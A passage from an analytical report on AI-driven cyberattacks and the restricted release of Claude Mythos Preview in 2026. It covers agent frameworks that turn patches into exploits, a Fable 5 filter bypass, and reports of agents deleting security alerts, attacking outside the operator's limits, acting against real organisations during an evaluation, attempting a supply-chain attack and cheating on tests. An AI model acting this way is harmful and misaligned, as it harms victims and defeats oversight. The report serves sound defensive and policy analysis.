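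### Countries the agents were supposed to avoid

The list of 28 countries included Russia, China, Iran, most of the former Soviet Union, and others such as Brazil, Thailand and South Africa. Blackpoint found no explanation for the list in the files. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian. Russian-speaking criminals often leave former Soviet countries alone to avoid trouble with the police there, but that wouldn't explain why the list included Brazil or Thailand.

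Twenty of the 440 servers were nevertheless in countries on the list. Nine were in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. One of the South African victims lost control of its whole domain. Markovic also names Russia, but GreyNoise's breakdown shows no victims there.

GreyNoise calls this an example of "Agents Gone Wild", but says it doesn't know why the agents deviated. An agent may have ignored the list, but there are simpler explanations. According to Blackpoint Cyber, an ordinary script applied the list by looking up the country of each internet address. Such lookups are sometimes wrong, and a company's server may be in a different country from the company. The attacker also kept merging target lists from several sources, and some entries could have gone unfiltered.

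A later note in the attacker's files contains an instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists, which supports the idea of a gap in the filter. Sixteen of the 20 victims were in those four countries. Perhaps the operator or an agent noticed that the filter had missed these countries and tried to correct it.

In OpenAI's simulated network, the record showed that GPT-5.3-Codex chose to enter the alert system and delete the alerts. The published PaperCut evidence shows that the campaign went beyond its limits, but not that an agent decided to exceed them. The cause makes little difference to the 20 victims. An operator who runs hundreds of attacks at once and barely checks each one can't reliably spare the people they intend to.

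### An American harness with a Chinese model

The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. This combination is easy to set up because Codex runs on the user's own computer, has public source code, and supports other companies' models.

OpenAI's safeguards mostly protect its models, and they work when requests pass through its own service. If Codex sends every request to a DeepSeek model instead, OpenAI has nothing to filter. Restricting Codex itself would achieve little, because equivalent programs such as OpenCode are freely available and ordinary programmers use the same tools.

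Earlier tests partly explain why a model below the frontier was enough. Nguyen and colleagues had used an inexpensive DeepSeek model to reproduce more than half of the published flaws they tested. PaperCut's flaws were more like those than like the browser and kernel flaws that most models have failed to exploit. With a public patch and a good harness, an attacker can exploit this sort of flaw without Mythos Preview.

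GreyNoise doesn't specify which DeepSeek model the attacker used, or whether it ran on DeepSeek's own service. If it did, DeepSeek could in principle have spotted the attacks and closed the account, but no company could have done so if the attacker ran the model privately. Another attacker in 2026, described by Unit 42, connected directly to DeepSeek's service and relied mainly on its model inside a different harness.

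## Attack frameworks found in use by threat researchers

In the PaperCut attacks, a person chose the target and stepped in several times while the agents worked. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a system that seems to have needed less supervision. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, found exploit_agent, a framework that turned patches for web software into attacks and launched them by itself.

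### exploit_agent

The framework was on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data) that its owner had left open to the internet. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it combined several agents and connected to both frontier and locally hosted models. The framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

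Agents had already carried out each of these steps in tests. The new development was that someone had combined them and targeted other people's websites.

The server also held victims' data and ordinary scripts. Some scripts guessed passwords or explored networks. Others installed webshells, small hidden programs that let an attacker return to a website and run commands. One script removed rival attackers' webshells, which implies that the attacker expected to find sites others had already broken into. The targets were therefore probably not well defended.

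Google inferred from the victim data that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The data shows that the operator had broken into something, but possibly with the password-guessing scripts rather than exploit_agent. Neither *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) nor *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) names a victim or a vulnerability that the framework exploited. Neither gives figures for attempts, successes or the time from patch to attack. Without those figures, exploit_agent's speed and reliability can't be compared with the laboratory results.

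Google named no group or country. It based its description of the operator on Russian-language comments in the code, which are weak evidence of anything except the language someone worked in. According to one comment, the language model keys are for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system. Riley quotes another phrase, an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user, so a model may well have written part of the framework.

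Otto writes that AI carried out the attack with no human involved at any stage. Google makes a narrower claim, which Otto also quotes, that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This covers the work from the patch to the exploit's launch, but not what happened after the exploit succeeded. A person may have run the other scripts, chosen which data to steal, or drawn up the list of websites to attack.

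### What changed after September

Google had been reporting steps towards this for months. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thought it might have prevented that by finding the flaw.

The next tracker came out on 8 September. CyberInsider reported that one criminal had used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large operation for stealing passwords and other credentials in under six hours. But eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* said that people were still directing the agents, and that Google had not seen a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild.

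Google changed its assessment because of what it found on the exploit_agent server. After that one discovery, it could no longer say "we have not seen one", but the discovery doesn't show that autonomous attacks had become common in the intervening two months, or that nobody had run one before. If the September statement was about complete attacks, a system that automates only discovery and exploitation would not contradict it.

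The other attackers in the November report mostly used agents for separate steps of an attack. Several used open-source frameworks built for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Riley mentions an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation, and an attacker who scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities between late August and early October. Google also found a group linked to China that was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.

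Google thinks attackers may prefer to use language models on N-days because there is less to study. A patch narrows the search to a few changed files, whereas an agent looking for a zero-day may have to read a whole program. After the PaperCut flaws became public, researchers at the security firm Huntress and elsewhere used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Against web software of this kind, exploit_agent could probably work as Google describes.

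### An autonomous attack that got nowhere

A case from May 2026 is better documented, though the agent failed. Unit 42 studied a Chinese-speaking attacker, based in Zhuhai, who sent orders to an agent through Telegram. The attacker had also automated the reading of advisories, using a separate program that collected new vulnerability announcements from 17 sources, had a DeepSeek model pick out the exploitable ones, and sent alerts to people instead of launching attacks.

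In the recovered 7 May session, the investigators found no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent began with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version, but that installation lacked a setting the exploit needed.

The agent decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort and looked for a more widely used product. It compared 10 product families and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because the public exploit for it was popular on GitHub. There were 25,209 n8n installations in China alone. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed around 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The record ends after the agent scanned more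 than 50 further targets without finding a suitable form.

All the break-ins Unit 42 confirmed came from the attacker's separate manual campaigns. The attacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. Unit 42 also found attempts against nine web servers and three remote-access systems. Across the manual and automated campaigns, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets.

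The agent can't be compared fairly with the person, because Unit 42 had the record of one agent session, while some of the manual work lasted days and used different flaws. The manual work may also have involved AI. The attacker had given Codex full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and those folders matched the successful campaigns, but the conversations weren't saved.

Unit 42 concludes that the attacker had "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" and that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because only the targets' settings stopped it. The first claim is too strong, since the agent never completed an attack. The agent also downloaded its exploits instead of writing them, so this case is a weaker test of turning an advisory into an attack than exploit_agent would be.

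The second claim could be right, but the session doesn't establish it. The agent found no victim among the 40 or so addresses it probed. If those were a random sample, up to about 7% of the 25,209 installations, or around 1,800, could still have been exploitable, and a more persistent agent might have broken into many of them. It is equally possible that almost nobody used the settings the exploit needed. The agent did abandon a poor target, research alternatives and check version numbers without help, which the GPT-4 agent of 2024 would probably have found difficult.

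The attacker had configured several models but relied mainly on DeepSeek. Claude Code was on the machine, but the records contain only connection tests and one request to install software. This is a reason for caution about exploit_agent, because an attacker can connect to a frontier model without using it much. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. It also said that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign when Unit 42 shared its findings.

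### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic described an attack carried out largely by agents. According to MSSP Alert's *Google*, a group backed by China used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies around the world and steal information, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six critical points in each attempt.

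If people made four to six decisions for each of the 30 companies, they made 120 to 180 during the 2025 campaign. That is a lot of human direction, even if it took little time compared with the agents' work. By contrast, Google reports no human decision between the patch and the attack for exploit_agent. The 2025 campaign was more serious in other ways, since its operators chose companies to spy on and broke into some of them.

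Later attackers have also used Claude. *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had found autonomous operations covering reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft.

### Disclosure and exploitation in 2026

Individual cases can't show whether agents have changed how often attackers exploit published flaws. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) covers the whole population of vulnerabilities. New disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

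The monthly averages come from Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Subtracting the zero-days from the total gives the approximate number of N-days:

| Exploited vulnerabilities, average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | about 2.5 | about 7 |

N-days therefore account for about 60% of the increase, which supports Google's view that most of the growth came from attackers exploiting published flaws. Zero-days still make up most of the total, but their monthly average depends heavily on August, when attackers exploited 22. If the average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025.

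These figures count vulnerabilities, not attacks or victims. A flaw adds one to the total whether attackers use it against 400 organisations or a single ministry. If agents mainly let attackers hit more organisations through the same flaws, the count would hardly change.

Neither Greig nor Mascellino gives a general figure for how long attackers took to exploit flaws after disclosure. The nearest thing is one example, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that one group exploited within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. This was quick but not unprecedented, since Mandiant's data from 2018 and 2019 already included N-days exploited within a week. A security research company's AI agent had found the BeyondTrust flaw, but neither account gives evidence that the attackers used AI.

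Mandiant's average time to exploit can't show whether agents have made attackers faster, because it mixes zero-days with N-days. To find out, Google or Mandiant would need to publish the time from patch to first attack for the N-days of 2026 alone and compare it with Mandiant's earlier samples.

Google is cautious about how much of the rise in N-days it attributes to AI. Its researchers write that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to analyse patches and announcements with language models than to look for new zero-days. But the monthly number of new flaws also roughly doubled from January to August, so attackers had more to choose from even if their methods stayed the same. A handful of vendors accounted for many of the disclosures. Better detection could also raise the number of flaws known to have been exploited.

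AI is more clearly linked to the discovery of flaws. Of the vulnerabilities that Google judged AI had probably found, 50% let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers aiming their agents at important software. It also warns that public records undercount AI discoveries, and it considers confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

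Counting published exploits is becoming less useful too. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of PHP's developers patching two flaws on 21 October, and that most didn't work. Google thinks language models probably wrote them. A study that recorded the date of the first public exploit without testing it could conclude that attackers had become much faster, when people were only publishing broken code sooner. More immediately, defenders have to find out which of the hundreds work.

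### Who gets caught

Several of the best-documented cases came to light because attackers' machines were exposed:

| Case | How investigators learned of it | Human part | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic investigated misuse of its own model | Four to six decisions per attempt | A few break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Unit 42's attacker, agent session | The agent exposed the attacker's files | None recorded after the initial task | No break-in |
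| exploit_agent | Exposed staging server | None reported between patch and attack | Stolen data on the server, but no proof of how the operator got it |
| Ransomware affiliates, 2026 | Exposed infrastructure | A person approved the AI's work | An estimated 62 organisations targeted |

The last row comes from The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). Affiliates are criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that another group supplies.

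Attackers who secure their staging servers and run open-weight models privately might not appear in any of these reports. They would probably be more skilled than the ones who get caught, so the known cases may understate what the best attackers can do with agents.

Autonomous attacks may also be overrepresented among the attacks investigators find, because agents can expose the attackers who use them. The attacker Unit 42 found was fairly careful, and had emptied folders and stopped some conversations from being saved. The agent caused the exposure when it responded to an order by sharing the attacker's entire home folder over the internet. If agents often make mistakes like this, attackers who give them a lot of freedom will be easier to find than those who work by hand.

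Failures are even harder to count. A victim's security team may notice a break-in, but an agent that studies a patch and produces nothing leaves no trace outside the attacker's computer. exploit_agent might have failed on 99 patches for each one it exploited. Unit 42 could describe the failures of the agent it investigated only because it had the session logs, and the attacker had deleted a list of other targets before the investigators arrived. Threat reports can show that an attack is possible, but they usually can't give a success rate, as *CVE-Bench* and *ExploitGym* do.

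The companies that publish these reports also sell protection. On the day of the exploit_agent report, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the news about autonomous attacks alongside a Google product that uses its Gemini models for defence. Unit 42's report recommends several Palo Alto Networks products and a service called Frontier AI Defense. These companies also investigate many break-ins, so they are among the few organisations with this kind of evidence. Unit 42 records its agent's failures in detail and exaggerates mostly in its conclusions. It seems reasonable to trust the technical findings in such reports more than words like "first" and "threshold".

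On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, one of the open-source testing frameworks, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had given advice on defending against the framework two weeks earlier. The warning is evidence from outside the industry that attackers have adopted agents, but it does not support the more specific claim that a system was exploiting new patches without supervision.

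### Noisy attacks

Google's analysts write that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". An agent free to choose its own actions tends to send many requests and leave behind code and other traces that a careful human attacker would avoid. GPT-5.3-Codex had the same weakness in OpenAI's simulated network, where it repeatedly set off alarms.

For now, this gives defenders a better chance of noticing an attack in progress, but the benefit depends on whether anyone can respond in time. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker took control of one school's whole network in seven minutes. A small organisation that reviews its alerts each morning would learn of such an attack hours too late. Automatic blocking could act soon enough, but would sometimes shut out legitimate users.

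Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve. Attackers could also make them stealthier without a better model, by limiting how many requests an agent may send or requiring it to test exploits on a private copy of the target software first. Both changes would slow the attack. An attacker after a particular company's secrets might accept the delay, but one trying to compromise as many websites as possible before their owners install the patch has less reason to.

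## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to restrict a model

The PaperCut attacker used a model from a company that publishes its models openly. In April 2026, five months before that campaign, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at building exploits, and declined to offer it to the public because of what it could do in security tests. Anthropic then spent the rest of the year working out who should have such models, and on what terms.

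### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. By then the usual benchmarks were no longer informative. According to Anthropic's system card, the model solved each of 35 capture-the-flag challenges in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, where an agent must trigger a known flaw, it succeeded on 83% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

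The difference was much larger in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox 147, which Anthropic sorted into 50 groups. In each attempt, the model had to decide which crashes were promising and build an exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which ran without the browser's sandbox. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. The card describes 250 attempts, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate 72%.

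However, nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different crash. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and it exploited four distinct bugs across both versions of the test. The 181 exploits therefore show how reliably the model could find and use the best bug available, which is all many attackers need, but they give little indication of what share of bugs it could exploit.

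To rule out memorised answers, Carlini and colleagues also had the model look for unknown flaws. Each agent ran in an isolated container with a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, and each started from a different file. Another agent then discarded trivial reports. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that gave full control of a server over the internet. It failed to build a remote exploit for Linux after several thousand scans, although it did build exploits that worked from an ordinary account on the machine.

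The researchers also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 published memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those without further help. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. These results are weaker evidence than the Firefox and Windows tests that Anthropic published in June, because the kernel flaws were old enough for the model to have read about them. In a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues argue that it didn't need the walkthroughs, because its exploits for unknown flaws were just as sophisticated. That is a good argument about the model's general ability, but it doesn't show how many of the 20 or so kernel successes came partly from memory.

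### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms limited the model to defensive security work.

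Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and wanted the partners to find and fix flaws in widely used software first. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's ability to develop exploits as a main reason for the restriction. They were most worried that it could both build primitives from a flaw and join them into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues think such models will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as automated bug-finding tools did, but that attackers could gain more at first if companies release the models carelessly.

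Within the programme, the main protection against misuse was the choice of partners. Anthropic monitored requests for misuse but didn't block them, because blocking would have interfered with the partners' work.

By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become slower than finding them. Finding a flaw protects users only if it is then fixed, and in April the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found.

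Fixing old flaws on this scale also creates many new N-days, so the programme only helps organisations that install the fixes before attackers have a model that can exploit the flaws. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise administrators to turn on automatic updates and treat security fixes as urgent.

### A decision outside the safety framework

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that name the capabilities that would require stronger protections. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from" that policy's requirements. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and found catastrophic risk to be low. It restricted the model because of a danger that this assessment didn't cover.

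Other companies have formal thresholds for models' ability to aid cyberattacks. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The Critical level includes the ability to build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold if it would help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed.

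None of these thresholds mentions N-days. An agent that exploits published flaws could reach OpenAI's High threshold by automating whole attacks, but it could not meet the zero-day test for Critical. Google DeepMind's thresholds depend only on the harm, not on the source of the flaw. Anthropic's assessment had no criterion for either zero-days or N-days.

A threshold based on zero-days can miss a serious danger from N-days. Carlini and colleagues write that N-days are "in some ways" more dangerous, because the patch helps an attacker find the bug. The PaperCut attacker needed only published flaws and a model that was probably far from able to find zero-days in hardened systems.

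Anthropic controls this work with filters that sort requests into three groups. The first is prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, which the company plans to block in all strong models released to the public. The second, "high risk dual use", includes exploit development, and Anthropic plans to block most of it. The third, "dual use", includes looking for vulnerabilities. Writing an exploit from an advisory belongs in the second group, whether or not a patch exists.

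### The AI Security Institute's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The easier ones were capture-the-flag tasks, each testing a narrow skill. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder tests were simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring a company network to fully controlling it. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure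 is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

On 30 April the institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores on the 95 narrow tasks, which had four levels of difficulty. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May.

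| Test | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.5 | Newer Mythos Preview, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level narrow tasks | 73%, or 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | not reported |
| The Last Ones, full takeover | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed | 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. The 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten attempts and about 6% to 51% for two. Even the rise from three to six could be due to chance. Completing Cooling Tower is somewhat better evidence of improvement, since no model had done so before.

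GPT-5.5's results in finding flaws and attacking a simulated office network led many people to conclude that it had caught up with Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model did as well if its user supplied more of the surrounding structure. But Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, which tests a different skill, building difficult exploits.

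The simulations also made the attacker's job easier. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further than the model did in these tests.

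Such testing has itself become hazardous, so outside testers need secure facilities as well as good test questions. Later in the year, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since examined why Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, attempted an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain. The institute also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

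### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The actual gap was shorter than that by every measure.

| Date in 2026 | Time since announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | | Selected partners get Mythos Preview |
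| 30 April | 23 days | The AI Security Institute finds GPT-5.5 about as strong on its tests; the public version has filters |
| 9 June | 9 weeks | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of similar strength, with filters |
| August | about 4 months | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close on exploit tests |

The August date matters most for defenders, because attackers could run GLM-5.3 without filters. Four months is a short time to repair the world's software. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a maintainer and publishing the details. A flaw reported on 7 April could have stayed private until 20 August, around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, and users of the affected software would still have had to install the patch after that.

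The head start was still useful because partners could look for flaws with a model that attackers didn't have, and learn how to handle the results. But the partners benefited before everyone else, and there is no way to calculate how many attacks the extra time prevented.

### Fable 5 and the export order

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters that send security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic also diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, and expected the filters to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattacks. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, outside researchers found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test.

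Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic ran this test itself and had lost sales because of the researchers' finding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter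 that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

The episode exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

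By this standard, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, while a bypass that let anyone turn new patches into exploits would score high on the first two.

OpenAI came under similar pressure when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Verified access for defenders

Filters that stop attackers from building exploits also stop people whose job is to test defences. Both companies therefore give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access, was already running in the spring with versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the company was helping government agencies and allied countries join.

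In October Anthropic expanded its own scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, studying malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on test targets, building exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
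| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity, and organisations must also confirm certain security measures. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team applicants also need evidence such as a testing accreditation or professional certificates, and must confirm they have done background checks. The company keeps most users' data to look for misuse.

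An individual maintainer can now use Mythos to check whether a reported flaw is real, but not to develop a full exploit. The distinction is fairly clear for memory errors, since turning a crash into an exploit takes a lot of work. For a simple web flaw, checking that it exists may mean exploiting it, so the filters will have to let some attacks through or block some legitimate checks. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks.

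These schemes have made it less important which model a customer uses. On two security tests listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5, part of the company's ordinary commercial line, scored higher without safeguards than Mythos 5.1 (67.6% against 61.7%, and 81.3% against 78.3%). By October, Anthropic was selling the public a model at least as capable on these tests as one it had restricted in September, and relying on filters and identity checks to control its dangerous capabilities.

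### Was it marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's abilities. In April, outsiders had little means of checking Anthropic's claim because the company couldn't describe flaws that were still unpatched. It published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of its private reports, so that people could later confirm it had written the reports by then. The hashes couldn't show whether the flaws were serious.

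Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues used this to estimate that the remaining findings included more than a thousand critical flaws. But the company sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 may not have been typical of the rest.

Later evidence rebuts most of the charge. The AI Security Institute confirmed that the model could do things no earlier model had done, and Epoch AI based its favourable verdict on about fifteen security benchmarks. Anthropic's claim about the model was sound, but it misjudged how long rivals would take to match it.

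### Was the access fair?

The launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, several of which sell security products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Outside the programme, a hospital's software supplier had to wait, and a small security firm had to compete against partners with a better tool.

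The best defence of the choice is that fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the patch. Giving the model to a few maintainers of widely used software therefore does more good, and carries less risk of a leak, than giving it to thousands of smaller firms. The argument is weaker as a reason to exclude volunteer projects that much other software depends on. Anil Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer, was still asking for access in August.

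Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and later opened a $35 million fund of usage credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. The October tiers let individuals apply. Access for foreign organisations remains less certain. When the government allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume on 26 June, it included only a set of US organisations, so partners elsewhere had to wait.

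### Companies judging themselves

Anthropic designed most of the tests, interpreted the results, decided to restrict the model and chose who could use it. Two months later it decided that its filters were good enough for Fable 5. Its own policy had not required the restriction, and a company under more commercial pressure could have sold the model given the same results. The delay cost Anthropic sales, which counts against the idea that it simply acted in its own interest, but the next such decision may cost it more.

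Government bodies and private groups tested Mythos Preview before its release, and other outside testers tried to break Fable 5's filters. Their testing was meant to inform the decision, which Anthropic made. The company has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and has promised the US government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards.

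The June order shows that a government can also judge badly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in resuming sales, but the Amazon finding would have been easier to assess if the government and the company had agreed before the launch which kinds of failure would justify a recall.

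## Whether governments should require testing before release

Anthropic decided which tests to run on Claude Mythos Preview and how to respond to the results. A government that wanted more say could require testing, require the company to report its findings, or impose a delay before release. The arguments for these three powers differ. As of December 2026, the EU legally requires testing of the most capable models, while the United States and Britain rely on voluntary testing. None of the three legally requires companies to wait for approval before release.

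### The rules in December 2026

The strictest rules for models in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them.

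The Act doesn't specify what a security test must contain, but a code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence, which the code describes as including automated exploit generation. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. They must normally report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The Commission can later order a company to restrict or recall a model, though this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

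California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires reports. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when it releases a new frontier model, but the developer chooses the tests. The law counts a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. A campaign like the one against PaperCut, which reached 440 servers, would probably fall below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

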